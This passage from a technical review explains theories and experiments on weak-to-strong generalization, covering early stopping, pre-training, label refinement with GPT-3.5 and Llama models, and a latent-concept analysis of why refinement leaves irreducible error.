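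Such a student's PGR would approach 1, but only if the correct answer lines up with one of the prominent directions in the student's features and features keep outnumbering labels. Wu and Sahai argue that without this alignment the error would level off above zero. They expect the student to imitate its supervisor once labels greatly outnumber features, or if the supervisor's mistakes lie along a direction that is fairly prominent for the student.

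### Stopping before the student learns the mistakes

A student that would eventually copy its supervisor completely can still outperform it if training stops early. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) showed this for two-layer networks in which the first layer is random and fixed, only the second layer learns, and the student has many more neurons than the supervisor. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) then derived formulas for the student's error at every moment of training.

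The student learns simple patterns quickly and complicated ones slowly. Its error comes from the patterns it has yet to learn, which become fewer during training, and from the supervisor's mistakes, which it gradually picks up. If training stops at the right moment, the student's error can be as low as roughly the square of the supervisor's, with errors measured as a share of the target's size, so a supervisor's error of 0.1 can lead to a student's error of about 0.01. If training never stops, the student reproduces the supervisor exactly.

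Medvedev and colleagues also proved that the student's error cannot fall below the square of the supervisor's error. If the ceiling error is zero, this limits PGR to about 0.9 for a supervisor with an error of 0.1, and to about 0.99 for one with an error of 0.01. PGR therefore approaches 1 only as the supervisor's error approaches zero. A supervisor with too few neurons to learn any of the target has an error close to 1, so squaring it barely reduces it. The best time to stop training the student depends on how complicated the target is and on the supervisor's error, neither of which a real supervisor would know.

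A penalty on large coefficients can play a role similar to early stopping. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) analyses linear models in which both supervisor and student are trained with this penalty. The student can beat a supervisor whose penalty was too small, but never one whose penalty was at or above its best value.

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) studies a student that learns its own features. Each example contains easy signals, hard signals or both, along with noise. In a picture of a dog, for instance, the face might be an easy signal and the tail a hard one. The linear supervisor learns only the easy signals, so it labels almost all the examples that have one correctly and guesses on the rest. The student learns the hard signals from examples that contain both kinds, where the labels are almost all correct, and can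 then classify examples that have only hard signals.

In a simulation by Oh and colleagues, 30% of the examples had only hard signals and the supervisor scored 85%. A student with 75 weak labels ended up close to that score, and one with 2,000 did better. A student with 20,000 came close to 100% early in training, while it still contradicted the supervisor's wrong labels, but its accuracy fell as training continued. They prove the early success but not the later decline. On a modified set of handwritten digits, the best average gain was only about 2.4 percentage points, and a student with 500 labels did slightly worse than its supervisor.

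### What pre-training contributes

A pretrained student may have already learned the part of the task that its supervisor cannot teach. Moniri and Hassani also study a setting where the target has an easy part specific to the task and a hard part that many tasks share. The student has the hard part from pre-training and learns the easy part from the weak labels. This resembles the pirate task, in which the labels provide the persona and the untuned model already has the facts. However, the analysis covers only one training step and assumes that the student starts with exact knowledge of the hard part.

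*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) relaxes both restrictions. Pre-training has narrowed the relevant feature down to a family of candidates with $s$ dimensions, and the student uses the weak labels to choose among them. The number of examples needed grows roughly as $s^{3/2}$, regardless of the input's full dimension. The student's feature matches the correct one only to within an error that depends partly on the supervisor's own error, so extra training does not make the match exact.

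They also prove that weak training preserves the student's features for other tasks if enough of the network's neurons represent those tasks. Fine-tuning on correct labels, by contrast, erases features that resemble the one being trained. But the theorem does not show that the labels themselves cause this difference, because the inputs also differ. Weak training uses inputs concentrated on the task, while fine-tuning on correct labels uses inputs spread evenly in all directions.

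Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, consider tasks so hard that a student with a random starting point learns nothing, even from correct labels. Pre-training places the student near enough to the target for training to pull it closer. As training goes on, the limit that they prove on its squared distance from the target moves towards

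$$\frac{7\delta G}{\mu}+\frac{2\phi^2}{\mu^2}$$

where $\delta$ is the size of the training steps, $G$ the noise in them, $\mu$ the strength of the pull towards the target and $\phi$ a bound on the bias from the supervisor. Smaller steps reduce the first term, but the second remains.

They also tested 154 versions of the language model Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, saved at successive points in pre-training, as students of models with about one billion parameters. On reward-modelling tasks, the earliest versions did not beat their supervisors. Later versions did, but their performance then levelled off. This plateau is consistent with an error floor set by the supervisor's bias, but does not establish it. The formula gives only an upper limit on the error, and the student could also have levelled off because further pre-training stopped improving its features for these tasks.

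### How these results fit with the bias bound

The bias bound assumes that the student can represent any blend of its original answers and the weak labels, that the model has a fixed size and unlimited labels, and that the blending weight is the same everywhere. Charikar et al. and Lang et al. drop the first assumption. Wu and Sahai drop the second by letting the model grow with the amount of data.

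Early stopping replaces the single blending weight with a separate weight for each pattern. In Oliveira and Paquette's model, the student starts from zero and learns each pattern at its own speed. When training stops early, the student is still close to its starting point on slow patterns but nearly matches the supervisor on fast ones. Its answers therefore need not lie on the straight line between its original answers and the supervisor's. This helps to the extent that the target lies in the fast patterns and the supervisor's mistakes lie in the slow ones.

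*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) sorts earlier theories in a similar way, by whether the student has more capacity than its supervisor, is regularised more strongly (such as with a larger penalty) or stops training earlier. It then studies a student with none of these advantages.

The theories also differ in what they measure. Somerstep and colleagues ask whether the student reaches the target, while most of the theorems above compare the student with its supervisor. Both kinds of result can hold at once. In the earlier example with perpendicular biases, the supervisor had an error of 1 and the best blend had an error of 0.8, so the student beat its supervisor but could not reach the target. Likewise, the straight-line student in the building example keeps its one-day overestimate however many labels of the same kind it receives.

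The assumption that the student cannot copy the supervisor's mistakes is doubtful for large language models. It is most plausible when only the last layer is trained, but Burns and colleagues got better results by fine-tuning the whole model. When they made the supervisor's answers easy to copy, PGR fell almost to zero. The two theories that come closest to perfect accuracy, those of Wu and Sahai and of Oh and colleagues, rely on mistakes that are close to random noise to the student. A false belief that a human supervisor applies consistently would be much easier for the student to learn.

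| Theory | Main assumption | Central result | Can the student reach the ceiling? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misfit (Charikar and colleagues) | Convex set of students that contains the target | Gain is at least the misfit | Only if all of the supervisor's error is misfit |
| Reverse KL (Yao and colleagues) | Same, for classification | Gain is at least the disagreement | Only if the disagreement accounts for all of the supervisor's excess error |
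| Expansion (Lang and colleagues) | Robust student; mistakes have correctly labelled neighbours | Error can fall below the supervisor's | Possible, but not guaranteed |
| Benign overfitting (Wu and Sahai) | Features outnumber labels; the signal stands out for the student | Error goes to zero above a threshold | Yes, in the limit |
| Early stopping (Medvedev and colleagues; Oliveira and Paquette) | Wide student; well-chosen stopping time | Error is at best about the square of the supervisor's | Only as the supervisor's own error goes to zero |
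| Feature learning (Oh and colleagues) | Enough examples have both easy and hard signals | Near-zero error with enough labels | Nearly; with abundant labels, training must stop early |
| Retained knowledge (Moniri and Hassani) | Pre-training supplies the hard part | Student learns the easy part and keeps the hard one | Only if the labels teach the easy part correctly |
| Elicitation (Awano and Suzuki) | Pre-training narrows down the candidate features | Student finds the right feature efficiently | Only to within the supervisor's error |
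| Warm start (Yao and colleagues) | Pre-training places the student near the target | Error falls, then levels off | Not guaranteed while the supervisor is biased |

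## How does label refinement correct weak labels?

In label refinement, the strong model writes its own training labels, using the weak labels only to see what kind of answer to give. When a weak supervisor such as Falcon-7B answers in a pirate voice but names the wrong actor, a student trained directly on that answer learns both the voice and the error. Refinement tries to keep the voice while drawing the facts from the strong model.

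Somerstep and colleagues set out the basic method in the transfer-learning paper:

1. The weak supervisor answers a set of questions.
2. The researchers pick a few of these questions, with their weak answers, as examples. They used five in the pirate task.
3. They put the examples in the untuned strong model's prompt, followed by one of the remaining questions without its weak answer. The strong model's reply is the *refined label* for that question.
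4. They repeat step 3 for every remaining question.
5. They fine-tune the strong model on the questions and refined labels, this time without the examples.

For the question about *The Left Handed Gun*, GPT-3.5's prompt contained pirate-style answers to other questions, but not the supervisor's own answer, John Wayne. GPT-3.5 replied with "Ahoy, me hearties!" and the correct name, Paul Newman. The examples may also contain mistakes. One of them, from Llama 2 7B, gives 2001 instead of 2000 as the year Virgin Australia started flying, but this hardly matters for a question about a film.

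After step 5, the student should talk like a pirate without being told to. At test time, the prompt described it only as an AI assistant responding to questions.

### Describing the style, or correcting one label at a time

Students trained on refined labels sometimes sounded less like pirates than students trained on weak labels. Somerstep and colleagues therefore tried a version of refinement called *infer-and-respond*. The strong model reads a batch of weak answers and describes their common style in one sentence. It then answers the questions again with that sentence as an instruction.

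In a task about explaining science through analogies, Llama 2 7B compared the principle of least action to a river flowing down a mountain, but said little about the principle itself. The strong model described the style as friendly and engaging, with relatable examples and metaphors, then wrote its own answer, which compared the principle to finding the quickest route through a crowded city. This version of refinement improved the style scores. It also lets a supervisor read and correct the style description before any training, which she cannot do when the strong model picks up the style without describing it.

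The *ask-to-improve* variant corrects labels one at a time. The strong model receives a question and its weak answer, with an instruction to improve the answer. Somerstep and colleagues designed it for cases where a set of weak answers might teach the strong model something harmful. They wanted a model to write about women more often when asked about people in 52 male-dominated jobs. The weak labels were short biographies of famous women with deliberate factual errors, such as calling the astronomer Vera Rubin a botanist. When the strong model had to infer the intended values from these biographies, it picked up harmful ones because the biographies misstated the women's achievements.

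Ask-to-improve avoided this problem. GPT-4o graded accuracy out of 10, and the researchers counted how many of the students' stories were about women.

| Model | Accuracy | Stories about women |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, untuned | 8.97 | 71% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, weak training | 7.80 | 100% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, ask-to-improve | 9.03 | 96% |
| GPT-4o-mini, untuned | 8.76 | 92% |
| GPT-4o-mini, weak training | 6.81 | 100% |
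| GPT-4o-mini, ask-to-improve | 8.77 | 98% |

The disadvantage is that the strong model sees the mistake it is supposed to remove, and may keep it. One false biography described the aerospace engineer Judith Love Cohen as a marine biologist who helped save a ship called Arctic Explorer 13. The corrected label called her an aerospace engineer, but still credited her with saving the ship.

### How wrong answers can point to the right concept

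Learning a task from examples in a prompt, with no change to the model's parameters, is called *in-context learning*. Somerstep and colleagues explain refinement by treating this as a form of Bayesian inference. The strong model starts with a weight $\alpha_k$ on each latent concept $k$, such as a persona. After it reads example questions $x_j$ with weak answers $y'_j$, its weights become

$$\text{new weight of } k \;\propto\; \alpha_k \prod_j p(y'_j \mid x_j, k)$$

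Here $p(y'_j \mid x_j, k)$ is the probability of the weak answer under concept $k$, and the weights still add up to 1. Suppose the pirate persona starts with a weight of one in a thousand, and each example is ten times as likely from a pirate as from any other persona. Five examples multiply the odds by 100,000, to about 100 to 1 in favour of the pirate, which is a weight of about 99%.

The supervisor's factual mistakes need not affect this inference. An accurate pirate is no more likely to name John Wayne than an accurate assistant is, so the mistake lowers the probability under both personas and cancels out when they are compared. Mistakes no longer cancel out if the strong model also has a concept for careless or dishonest answers, because they then count as evidence for that concept. This may explain the failure with the false biographies.

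The examples change how much the strong model uses each concept, but in this theory they do not change the answers that belong to a concept. Its refined answers are therefore, on average, weighted averages of answers it could already give. Refinement can reach the target only if the target lies in the set of all such weighted averages, called the *convex hull*, so the strong model must already have the ability it needs.

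In the earlier building example, three jobs took 10, 20 and 30 days, and the supervisor labelled them 12, 19 and 32. Suppose the strong model has two estimation methods, one that gives 10, 20 and 30 days and one that gives 30, 20 and 10. Every mixture of the two gives 20 days for the middle job and a total of 40 for the other two. The mixture closest to the supervisor's labels puts all its weight on the correct method, so her mistakes disappear. But a mistake survives if it looks like a partial preference for another concept. If she had written 12, 20 and 28, for example, a mixture of 90% the correct method and 10% the other would match her labels exactly, mistakes included.

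Refinement removes most random mistakes when there are few concepts and many labels. The convex hull of $K$ concepts has at most $K-1$ dimensions, whereas independent mistakes in $n$ labels spread over $n$ dimensions. On average, at most $(K-1)/n$ of the mistakes' squared size remains, which is 1% for 11 concepts and 1,000 labels.

Label refinement has the same geometry as the misfit theorem of Charikar and colleagues. In the theorem, the limit on what the student can learn filters out mistakes in the weak labels. Refinement filters them out by prompting the strong model before any of its parameters change, so it works even if the student could have learned every mistake.

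Nobody computes the closest mixture, because the learner has no access to the separate concepts. Somerstep and colleagues present the calculation as an analogy for the effect of the examples in the prompt.

### The 2024 error bound

The transfer-learning paper also proves a bound on the student's error for a simplified strong model. Answers are numbers, and each concept is a linear rule that predicts the answer from $d$ input features. Let $n_{\text{re}}$ be the number of refined labels, $n_{\text{ICL}}$ the number of examples in the prompt, and $k^*$ the concept that the student should learn. Up to a constant factor, the student's squared error is at most

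$$\frac{d\,\sigma^2}{n_{\text{re}}} + \sum_{k \ne k^*} \frac{\alpha_k}{\alpha_{k^*}}\, e^{-\rho\, n_{\text{ICL}}}$$

The first term is the usual error from fitting a linear rule to answers with random noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and it halves when the number of refined labels doubles. The second term is the error from using the wrong concepts. It shrinks exponentially with the number of examples in the prompt, but extra refined labels made with the same prompt do not reduce it.

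The rate of exponential decline, $\rho$, depends on the supervisor. For a biased supervisor it is $c^2/36\sigma^2$, where $c$ is her overlap with the right concept. For a supervisor who is right on average but adds noise of variance $\sigma'^2$, it is $1/16(\sigma^2+\sigma'^2)$. For a biased supervisor with $c = 0.8$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.1$, five examples reduce the second term to 41% of its starting value, and 26 reduce it to 1%. Halving the overlap quadruples the number of examples needed.

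These constants are not reliable, because parts of the proof treat the inputs as having a variance of 1 when the stated assumptions imply 1/3. The exponential decline does not depend on this slip. It does depend on four assumptions:

- The strong model is a weighted mixture of linear rules, and the rules' coefficient vectors are perpendicular and of equal length.
- The target is exactly one of these rules, and the strong model already gives it some weight.
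- A biased supervisor has some overlap with the right rule and none with any other.
- The strong model treats the examples as independent correct answers and updates its concept weights by Bayes' rule.

The third assumption seems the hardest to defend, because it rules out a supervisor whose mistakes resemble another concept, like the one who wrote 12, 20 and 28 days. Somerstep and colleagues call the fourth "admittedly strong", and give a second analysis that treats text as a sequence of words with separators between the examples. It shows that, with enough examples, the strong model identifies the right concept if the weak answers are closer to what the strong model would write under that concept than to what the supervisor would write under a different one, with an allowance for the separators. It doesn't give a formula for the error at a given number of examples.

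Taken at face value, the bound implies that refinement is consistent, since both terms go to zero as both numbers grow. The same group's later paper uses a more general model and concludes that refinement usually leaves some weight on wrong concepts, which causes an irreducible error.

### The 2024 experiments

Somerstep and colleagues tested refinement on the pirate persona, mathematics and explaining science through analogies. The weak supervisors were the small open models Falcon-7B, Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2B, though Falcon was not used for mathematics. The students were GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini. OpenAI had already fine-tuned both as chatbots, so "untuned" here means only that they had not received the training under study.

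GPT-4o graded the answers. In the persona and explanation tasks, it gave each answer separate scores for content and style, and the researchers averaged ten gradings. In mathematics, it compared the reasoning and final answer with a key.

On the persona task, weak training lowered the content scores, and lowered them more when the weak labels were worse. Refinement kept the content scores close to the untuned model's, and sometimes above them. For GPT-4o-mini, the researchers also tried bootstrapping and the doubled data that stood in for the confidence loss. The scores below list content first, then style, on 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness.

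| Supervisor | Refinement | Bootstrapping | Doubled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 7.33 / 7.99 | 3.79 / 8.42 | 7.92 / 2.38 |
| Gemma 2B | 7.07 / 7.70 | 5.29 / 8.47 | 6.45 / 5.65 |
| Mistral 7B | 7.07 / 7.85 | 3.12 / 7.87 | 7.18 / 3.57 |
| Falcon-7B | 7.58 / 5.70 | 2.88 / 4.49 | 6.14 / 3.57 |

Refinement was the only method that did fairly well on both scores with every supervisor. Its style scores were at most 0.8 points below bootstrapping's, and its content scores were at least 1.8 points higher. The comparison used doubled data instead of the real confidence loss, so it provides little evidence about the confidence loss itself.

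The persona transferred less well on 100 general requests from AlpacaEval, another test. With Llama 2 7B as the supervisor, refinement scored 6.71 for style and bootstrapping scored 8.65. In a 2025 rerun with GPT-4o-mini, Somerstep and colleagues again found that refinement preserved accuracy but did not fully transfer the persona.

The mathematics prompts contained three examples for GSM8K and two for MATH, a harder set of competition problems. Weak training did not improve GPT-3.5-Turbo in any of the six combinations of supervisor and data set, but refinement did. For GPT-4o-mini, refinement beat weak training, but the gains over the untuned model were small. Somerstep and colleagues suggest that stronger students may need more sophisticated refinement. Alternatively, GPT-4o-mini may already have been using most of its mathematical ability without help, leaving little for the examples to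 bring out.

In the later GSM8K comparison, GPT-3.5-Turbo did better when trained on refined labels than on weak labels, but worse than when trained on GPT-4o's answers.

### Keeping the answers on which two models agree

A refined label can still be wrong, and the basic method has no step that checks it. Yang, Ma and Liu (*Weak-to-Strong Reasoning*, 2024) developed a similar method at about the same time and added a check. Their strong model, Llama 2 70B, solved each problem with four randomly chosen weak solutions in its prompt. They kept a problem for training only if the strong model's final answer matched the supervisor's.

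The check works because two models that solve a problem differently are unlikely to reach the same wrong number. On GSM8K, 88% to 92% of the matching answers were correct. But on a yes-or-no question, two models guessing at random would agree half the time.

Yang and colleagues compared several training sets on GSM8K. For the last column, they used the answer key to keep only the refined labels with correct final answers, which a real supervisor could not do. All figures are percentages of test problems solved.

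| Supervisor | Supervisor's score | All weak labels | All refined labels | Refined labels that match | Refined labels that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 33.8 | 42.4 | 59.1 | 61.7 | 64.3 |
| Gemma 2B | 25.2 | 29.0 | 58.6 | 59.2 | 63.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 59.5 | 61.3 | 62.3 | 65.4 | 66.6 |

With the two less accurate supervisors, most of the improvement came from the strong model rewriting the labels, and the check added one to three points. With Mistral 7B, rewriting added only one point and the check added three. A perfect check would have added another one to five points.

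Much of the benefit came before fine-tuning. Llama 2 70B solved 18% of the problems when the prompt asked it to think step by step. With four of Gemma 2B's solutions in the prompt, it solved 56%, although Gemma solved only 25%. A more carefully selected set of four raised the score to 64%, but Yang and colleagues note that it is difficult to select good examples without knowing the correct answers.

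They then repeated the process with the newly trained models. After the second round, the best students had a PGR between 71% and 79%, compared with 8% to 22% for weak training. The ceiling was about 72% accuracy.

A further stage used the supervisor's mistakes as examples of what to avoid. The student answered each problem ten times, and the researchers treated an answer as correct if it came up at least six times. They then trained the student to prefer a solution with that answer over one with a different answer. One solution in each pair came from the supervisor. In one problem, Bob has 10 roommates and John has five more than twice as many. The supervisor overlooked "twice" and answered 15, so the student learned to prefer its own solution, which gave 25.

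With the better of two training algorithms, accuracy rose to 68% with Llama 2 7B as the supervisor, 65% with Gemma 2B and 72% with Mistral 7B. The Mistral 7B result matches the ceiling. In a test with Llama 2 7B, training on pairs made only from the student's own solutions did not improve accuracy, so the weak labels were still useful at this stage.

The results on MATH are harder to interpret. With Llama 2 7B as the supervisor, only 46% of the matching answers were correct. Before the preference stage, refinement gave PGRs of 72%, 65% and 29% for the three supervisors, but the ceiling was only about 18% accuracy. With Gemma 2B, the gap between supervisor and ceiling was 31 of the 500 test problems, so each additional correct answer raised PGR by about three percentage points.

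After the preference stage, the students beat the ceiling model on the two hardest levels of MATH. Yang and colleagues attribute this to what the students learned from incorrect solutions. The comparison also favours the students, because the ceiling model was trained only to imitate correct solutions and had no preference training.

Refinement worked poorly on OlympicArena, a set of very hard problems that the researchers chose to resemble future conditions. The supervisor, Llama 3 8B Instruct, scored 11.8%. The much larger Llama 3 70B scored only 8.6% with weak solutions in its prompt and 9.6% after training on its own matching solutions. Training on the supervisor's matching solutions gave 12.8%. The full process, with a second round and the preference stage, reached 15.7%, compared with 12.5% for weak training, a difference of ten problems out of 313. The strong model's own answers are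 good labels only if a few examples can bring out its ability.

### Choosing which labels to rewrite

Later methods rewrite some labels and keep others. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) fine-tune the strong model before it rewrites any labels. The supervisor answers each problem ten times, and the strong model trains on the problems where one answer clearly dominates. The fine-tuned model then answers each remaining problem ten times, and the researchers again keep those with consistent answers. Finally, they train a fresh copy of the strong model on both sets.

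The second step brings back problems that the supervisor found hard. As Shi and colleagues made their filter stricter on MATH, the labels became cleaner, but past a certain point the student trained on them got worse. The average difficulty of the remaining problems also fell, from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale, and the share about counting and probability fell from 10.8% to 4.3%.

On GSM8K, with DeepSeek 7B supervising DeepSeek 67B, PGR was 51% for weak training, 83% after filtering and 90% after adding the rewritten problems. With Llama 3 models, it rose from 7% to 99% and then 121%, but the gap between supervisor and ceiling was less than six points, so at 121% the student beat the ceiling by about one point. These are the best results across several filter settings, and a supervisor without correct answers could not tell which setting was best.

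*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* uses a classifier to predict whether the strong model can answer a question correctly. If the prediction is yes, the strong model's own answer becomes the label. Otherwise, the method adjusts the weak label based on the labels of similar questions and trains the strong model on the result.

In *Strong Empowered and Aligned Weak Mastered Annotation for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2025) have the strong model write a small decision tree with relevant knowledge about each example. The weak supervisor then uses the most informative parts of the tree to make the final choice of label. The team tested this method on six sets of preference data, where each label marks the better of two responses. It could suit tasks in which the supervisor knows what people want but lacks the knowledge to judge the answers.

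*Trust Functions* (2026) filters weak labels instead of rewriting them. It trains a small network to predict from a model's internal activations which weak labels are correct, and uses the predictions to select training data. This can remove wrong labels but, unlike refinement, cannot replace them with correct ones.

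## Why does refinement leave an error that more weak labels cannot remove?

In label refinement, the strong model has to infer from a few weak answers which latent concept the supervisor is using. A few answers rarely identify the concept, so the strong model writes some of the new labels under a different one. Collecting more weak labels doesn't help if each prompt still holds the same number of examples, because the strong model then infers the wrong concept just as often, and the student still learns it along with the right one.

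Somerstep and colleagues derive this result in the refinement paper, and it seems to contradict their earlier bound, under which the error vanishes as prompts grow. Both results can hold, depending on whether the target uses one concept or several and how the supervisor distorts it.

### The latent concept model

The model has four parts: a question $x$, a hidden concept $k$, a strong answer $y$ and a weak answer $y'$. To answer a question, a language model first picks a concept, with probabilities that may depend on the question, and then writes an answer that fits the concept.

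The questions are the same in the source and the target, and so are the strong model's answers under any given concept. Training only has to change the concept weights.

The weak answers in the target are the ones the supervisor actually writes under each concept, while those in the source are the ones the strong model expects from a weak supervisor under that concept. Any difference between the two is the supervisor's *distortion*. Somerstep and colleagues allow for it because an untuned model is unlikely to know exactly which mistakes a particular supervisor makes.

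The learner can sample strong answers from the source and weak answers from the target, but never observes a concept or a strong answer from the target.

The model also assumes that a weak answer affects the refined label only by changing which concept the strong model picks. Real models can violate this assumption by copying details from the weak answer, as when the corrected biography of Judith Love Cohen kept the invented ship. This copying adds to the error described below.

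### The confusion matrix

The central result concerns the concept weights in the refined labels. It is easiest to derive when the strong model sees one weak answer at a time. For a given question:

1. The supervisor answers under concept $k'$ with probability $t_{k'}$, the target weight, and writes the weak answer $y'$ with probability $q(y' \mid k')$.
2. The strong model reads $y'$ and uses Bayes' rule to give each concept $k$ a probability $p(k \mid y')$. This depends on its own source weights and on what it expects weak answers to look like.
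3. It picks a concept with these probabilities and writes the refined label under that concept.

Averaging over everything the supervisor might have written gives the refined weight $r_k$:

$$r_k = \sum_{k'} t_{k'}\, C(k \mid k'), \qquad C(k \mid k') = \sum_{y'} q(y' \mid k')\, p(k \mid y')$$

$C(k \mid k')$ is the probability that the strong model answers under $k$ when the supervisor meant $k'$. Statisticians call a table of these probabilities a *confusion matrix*. If the strong model always guessed correctly, $C(k \mid k)$ would be 1 for every concept, and the refined labels would have the target weights. Otherwise, they have those weights only if the wrong guesses happen to balance out.

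The formula does not contain the number of weak labels. As the number of refined labels grows, a student trained on them converges to a mixture with weights $r_k$, even if these differ from the target weights $t_k$. With two concepts, A and B, the student's irreducible error is $(r_A - t_A)^2$ times the squared distance between the average answers under A and B.

### An example with analogies

Suppose the strong model explains science by analogy under concept A and in plain technical terms under concept B. Its source weights are 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B. The supervisor follows the concepts less reliably, so her answers contain an analogy 80% of the time when she means A and 30% when she means B. For now, assume that the strong model's predicted rates match these exactly, so there is no distortion.

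After reading one weak answer with an analogy, the strong model gives A a probability of

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.3} = 0.4$$

The same calculation for an answer without an analogy gives 0.04/0.60, or about 0.07. If the target is all A, 80% of the weak answers contain an analogy, so A's average share of the refined labels is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.07, or about 1/3. Two thirds of the student's training labels are therefore plain explanations, even though it should always explain by analogy.

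A's share will usually fall within about three percentage points of 33% with 900 refined labels and within about 0.3 points with 90,000, so the extra labels only bring the student closer to the wrong mixture.

The strong model answers under A one time in three when the supervisor means A, and one time in six when the supervisor means B. If the target share of A is $t$, the refined share is $t/3 + (1-t)/6$, or $(1+t)/6$. This lies between 1/6 and 1/3, and it equals $t$ only when $t$ is 0.2, the weight the strong model initially gave A. Without distortion, a short prompt moves the refined labels back towards the source.

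In this example, the result would be worse if the strong model always chose the most likely concept instead of picking one at random. A's probability never exceeds 0.4 after one weak answer, so every refined label would be a plain explanation.

### Longer prompts and the 2024 bound

Five weak answers in the prompt give the strong model more evidence. If all five contain an analogy, the probability of A is 0.97. It falls to 0.78 if four do, 0.28 if three do and 0.04 if two do. When the target is all A, the average probability is about 0.70 with five answers, 0.88 with ten and 0.98 with twenty.

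These are averages over many possible prompts. The basic method uses the same few examples for every question, so the outcome also depends on which examples happen to be picked. About a quarter of five-answer prompts contain three analogies or fewer, and using one of them would give refined labels with a share for A below 0.3. This may partly explain why choosing examples more carefully helped Llama 2 70B on GSM8K in the experiments by Yang and colleagues.

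The share that goes to the wrong concept falls from 0.30 with five answers in the prompt to 0.12 with ten and 0.02 with twenty. The bound in the transfer-learning paper, where the target is also a single concept, has the same exponential decline.

In the refinement paper, Somerstep and colleagues give an example of refinement with a prompt that has a single target concept. They note that every other concept keeps some weight unless the examples would be impossible under it. Some weight does remain at any fixed prompt length, but adding examples can make it as small as desired. In the analogy case, about 16 more weak answers eventually cut it by a factor of ten or more. A supervisor could therefore make refinement consistent by lengthening the prompt as she collects labels, and the prompt would need to grow only with the logarithm of the number of labels. For a single target concept that the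 strong model can tell apart from the others, the two papers differ mainly in whether the prompt can grow.

The idea that a prompt selects a hidden concept comes from *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* by Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021). In their theory, each document in the pretraining text has one concept, which a model must infer to predict the next word. For instance, a biography tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. The model therefore continues the prompt "Albert Einstein was German. Mahatma Gandhi was Indian. Marie Curie was" with "Polish", even though natural text doesn't jump from one person to the next like this.

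Xie and colleagues prove that a long enough prompt selects the right concept if the concepts are *distinguishable*, meaning that each example carries more evidence about the concept than the model loses through the unnatural joins between examples. Longer examples carry more evidence. In experiments on small artificial data sets, accuracy rose with both the number and the length of the examples, and the effect depended on the hidden concepts in the training data. In some settings, the models did better with no examples.

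A paragraph in pirate dialect gives far more evidence about the intended concept than the presence or absence of an analogy does, so five such paragraphs should be nearly enough to identify it. Yet with Falcon-7B as the supervisor, GPT-4o-mini's style score on AlpacaEval after refinement was only 4.10 out of 10. Somerstep and colleagues treat the similar shortfall in their 2025 rerun as an example of the bias in their theory. They may be right, but another possible explanation is that GPT-4o-mini's default pirate style is milder than the supervisor's.

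### When the target mixes concepts

Lengthening the prompt can fail when the target uses more than one concept. Suppose the target is half concept A and half concept B, and the supervisor picks a concept separately for each answer. With one weak answer in the prompt, A gets (1 + 0.5)/6 = 0.25, but it should get 0.5.

With many answers, about 55% contain an analogy, which is halfway between the 80% expected under A and the 30% expected under B. But the strong model assumes that one concept produced the whole prompt, so it looks for the concept that fits better. Each answer changes the logarithm of the odds in favour of A by an average of

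$$0.55 \ln\frac{0.8}{0.3} + 0.45 \ln\frac{0.2}{0.7} \approx -0.024$$

The evidence slightly favours B, and it accumulates as the prompt includes more answers. A's average share is about 0.37 with 100 answers, 0.23 with 1,000 and 0.01 with 10,000, and it approaches zero as the number of answers grows.

By Xie and colleagues' general rule, a long prompt selects the concept whose predictions have the smallest KL divergence from the examples, apart from the effect of the joins between them. In the analogy case, the prompt selects A if more than about 56% of the answers contain an analogy, and B otherwise. A target that is 53% A would therefore end up as all A, and one that is 52% A as all B.

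The refinement paper gives an approximate formula for prompts with several examples. The formula averages each concept's likelihood over the possible prompts before rescaling the weights to add up to 1, but the rescaling should come first, and the order changes the result. With one answer and a target that is all A, the formula gives 0.31 instead of 1/3. With the half-and-half target, it gives A instead of B for long prompts. The conclusion that refinement misses the target still holds when the order is corrected.

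A long prompt could still recover a mixture in two situations. One is when all the answers in the prompt share a concept. If half the annotators always try to use analogies and the other half always aim for plain explanations, a researcher could fill each prompt with answers from one annotator. Long prompts would then identify each annotator's concept, and half the refined labels would be A. The researcher would need some outside information, such as the annotators' names, to know which answers belong together.

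The other is when the strong model already represents the mixture as a single concept. A concept C, "use an analogy about half the time", would predict the 55% rate better than A or B, so the model would select it given a long enough prompt. This makes the distinction between single and mixed targets less clear than the theory suggests. For example, a teacher who uses analogies only for abstract topics is mixing two styles, but a capable model may also represent her rule as one concept, and we can't check because nobody has a list of a language model's concepts.

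### How distortion can point to the wrong concept

So far, the strong model has had the correct rates at which the supervisor uses analogies under each concept. Suppose instead that the target is all A, but the supervisor is poor at analogies and uses one in only half of her answers. The strong model's predicted rates are still 80% under A and 30% under B.

One weak answer now gives A a share of 0.23, barely above its original 0.2. With a very long prompt the share falls to zero, because 50% is below the 56% at which A starts to win. Although the supervisor means A in every answer, her answers look more like B.

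The table gives A's average share of the refined labels in each of these cases.

| Case | Target | 1 answer in the prompt | 5 answers | 20 answers | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All A, no distortion | 1 | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.98 | 1 |
| Half A, concept picked afresh for each answer | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Half A, one concept per prompt | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.5 |
| All A, analogies in only half the answers | 1 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0 |

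The supervisor can't find the distortion by studying her own labels. Even with unlimited labels, she would see an analogy rate of 50%, which an undistorted supervisor would also produce for a target that is 40% A.

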